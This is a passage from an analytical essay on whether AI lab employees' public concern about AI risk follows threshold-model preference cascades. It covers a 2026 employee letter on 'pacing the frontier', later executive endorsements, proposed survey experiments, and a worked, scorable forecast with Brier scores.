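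Little evidence supports a cascade after publication. The list grew by 90 names between the first and second days and by 100 over the next four days, so growth slowed as the public total rose. Even if all 190 signed only because of the 1,134 before them, each earlier signer would have brought in 0.17 others on average, far below the one or more that a growing cascade requires. The organisers may have needed time to check names, which would make late growth look slower than it was. Still, the counts look more like the end of a recruitment drive than the start of a cascade.

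A cascade could have run its whole course in the private phase, before the launch. To test this, researchers would need the time of each signature, the number of colleagues each signer knew had signed, and ideally data from a company or team where organisers withheld that number. The times alone would help, because a burst at several companies at once on 21 July would suggest that the shock prompted people to sign, while batches after each round of messages would suggest that recruitment did.

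### What the signers revealed

thezvi reads the letter as strong evidence that support for caution is greater than people had thought. That can be true without anyone having hidden an opinion, since observers may simply have misjudged how many employees were worried. Employees may also have reached their view only that summer.

The letter's wording makes it hard to tell what its signers privately think. The writers distinguished preparing to slow AI from slowing it, and chose "pace" over "pause". thezvi thinks they said about as much as they could without losing signers. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" let readers think of current security problems while some signers meant human extinction. A milder text lowers the threshold for signing, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would sign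 a stronger one.

Signers also disagreed with one another. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. A forecaster who counted all 1,324 signers as people who secretly favour stopping AI would be badly wrong.

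Critics accused signers of feigning worry to win favourable regulation or advertise their products. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed because "I agree with the statement," and adds that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. His account is some evidence of sincerity, but he is defending himself and people he knows. Hidden motives, like hidden fears, can explain any signature after the fact.

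John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made the most interesting comment for threshold models. He said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". If he is right, the statement created common knowledge, which Yudkowsky thought no development in AI would do, though of a narrower proposition and among a small audience. That common knowledge would also have come from people rather than from a demonstration of dangerous AI, which is closer to Grace's account, in which early speakers make it less embarrassing for others to speak. The Hugging Face breach complicates her case, because some signers may have treated it as an alarm.

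### The executives in September

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg did not join them, and three days later he implied that the industry had no need to slow down together (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls it rare for the major labs to agree on something so critical, but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

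The opinions were not new when one executive spoke and others followed in what looks like a short cascade. Altman had said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Anthropic had published its position in June. If an analyst's record began on 12 September, Altman's exposure at adoption would be one. If it began in July, he would have spoken before Amodei's essay and after Anthropic's statement. The inferred order depends on which statement the analyst counts as adoption.

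The executives were also responding to the same events, including the breach and Coxon's resignation, and they may have talked to one another beforehand. Four executives are too few for any statistical test to distinguish between these explanations.

The commitments are more promising material for these models than the opinions. Signers of the July letter said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If that were strictly true, no number of cautious rivals would persuade a company to slow. But a company that would slow if its main rivals did has a threshold, which a binding agreement could reach. Altman's promise to match Anthropic looks like that kind of conditional commitment, but it covered evaluators, a much smaller concession than delay,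 so nobody can infer from it what he would do if Anthropic stopped training.

The pledges may have raised concern further outside the industry. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that more people beyond Silicon Valley and Washington became alert to the risks. The cause could be influence, because company leaders had made worry respectable, or information, because the public learned that insiders were worried.

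### What to take from the models

Forecasters can reasonably use threshold models to justify wider uncertainty and to allow for the possibility that concern will change abruptly without an obviously large cause. In practice, this often means a forecast with two peaks. Suppose a petition has a 94% chance of staying near 1,500 signatures and a 6% chance of reaching 6,000. The average is 1,770, which matches neither outcome, and reporting only that number would leave out the possible abrupt rise that was the reason for using the model.

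Open concern about AI could shrink as well as grow, as the crowds in Leipzig did. Expecting a larger turnout made left-leaning protesters in Germany more likely to join and students in Hong Kong less likely, so news that a thousand colleagues have signed a statement might encourage a nervous researcher to sign or persuade her that her name isn't needed. Signing carries little risk once employers approve, which makes encouragement seem more likely, but no experiment has tested this with AI staff.

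The models can't predict when a cascade will happen, because even with a known threshold distribution, the timing depends on when something moves people past the tipping point. They also don't provide a universal critical share. The 25% from Centola's experiment is specific to the naming game, and it isn't clear whether the equivalent here would be a quarter of all employees, researchers, voters or members of Congress. In the July letter, one in 25 employees was enough to attract endorsements from two of the largest companies, partly because those employees included people who run the companies.

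The models also can't justify certainty that the silent majority agrees. Silence fits either of the two crowds that stall at six, one of which is a single newcomer away from a riot. A forecaster who believes in hidden agreement should write down beforehand what would change her mind. If a well-designed private survey of staff found the same level of concern as they express publicly, and staff guessed that level correctly, she should largely abandon the idea for that workforce.

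Failed petitions, like failed protests, help locate a tipping point. Commentators rarely write about petitions that fail, so forecasters should record them as they appear.

### Measuring thresholds before forecasting

Researchers could estimate a threshold distribution for AI staff by using the strategy method with a random sample at one company, asking who would sign a particular statement by name. Suppose the answers came out like this:

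| Colleagues who have signed | Employees who say they would sign |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 58% |

In this invented company, 4% of staff would sign unprompted. Signing could not spread beyond 9%, because even with 10% on the list only 9% would be willing to sign. With 25% on the list, 40% would be willing, so the tipping point lies between 10% and 25%. An organiser who published names as they came in could therefore expect fewer than 10% of staff to sign, whereas one who privately collected conditional promises from 25% and published them together could expect the total to climb to between 55% and 58%.

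These forecasts could be proved wrong, and they differ from what a simple poll of support would suggest. They also have the usual weaknesses. People may not do what they say, teammates influence them more than strangers do, and another incident like the Hugging Face breach could change every figure in the table within a week. The researchers should repeat the questions after any such event and publish their forecast before the organisers launch anything.

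An even stronger test would be an experiment in which researchers tell a random half of the sample how many colleagues privately agree with a statement, then offer everyone the chance to sign it. If 4% would sign without the information and 6% with it, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The full sample would equal more than two-thirds of Anthropic's staff, so the study would need several companies to cooperate.

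### A forecast that can be scored

"A preference cascade about AI is coming" can't be scored, because it names no group, act, level or date. In October 2026 a forecaster could instead write:

*By 31 March 2027, organisers will have published a list of at least 2,600 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google who have signed a single statement asking for AI development to be slowed, or for the means to slow it.*

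That is about a tenth of the employees Trask counted, and more than twice the 1,095 who had signed the July letter. The question needs a rule about anonymous signers, because the 1,095 must include some, as only 867 people at all companies had given their names that day. One workable rule is to count them if the organisers confirm they have checked where each person works. The forecaster should also say which source settles the question, and what happens if the organisers take the list down.

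Next comes the probability, in steps that others can dispute. The figures here are illustrative. Say there is a 50% chance that many more staff privately agree than have said so, a 20% chance, if they do, that their thresholds would let a cascade run, and a 40% chance, if both are true, that something sets it off by March:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Ordinary recruitment, or a shock that changes people's minds, might produce the same total without hidden agreement. Adding 2% for those routes brings the forecast to 6%. Even if the forecaster were certain of hidden agreement, the forecast would rise only to 10%. Surveys of private concern help estimate only the probability of hidden agreement, and most of the remaining doubt is about thresholds and triggers.

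A standard way to grade the forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Compare the 6% forecast with a rival's 2%, which leaves out cascades altogether:

| Outcome | Score for 6% | Score for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The list reaches 2,600 | 0.8836 | 0.9604 |
| It does not | 0.0036 | 0.0004 |

If the list falls short, the rival scores slightly better, but one result can't show who was right. Over 50 comparable questions, with the same two probabilities each time, the forecasters tie if exactly two of the events happen, and the one who allowed for cascades wins if three or more do. The questions should concern different groups and periods, because one shock could decide many of them at once.

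Winning would show that allowing for abrupt change improved the forecasts, but not that cascades caused the changes. To test for cascades, the forecaster needs a second question, such as whether a statement's total number of signatures will at least double in the 30 days after its organisers first publish it. A cascade among people reading the list should produce that growth, whereas gathering names beforehand should not. The July letter's total grew by 17% in its first five days.
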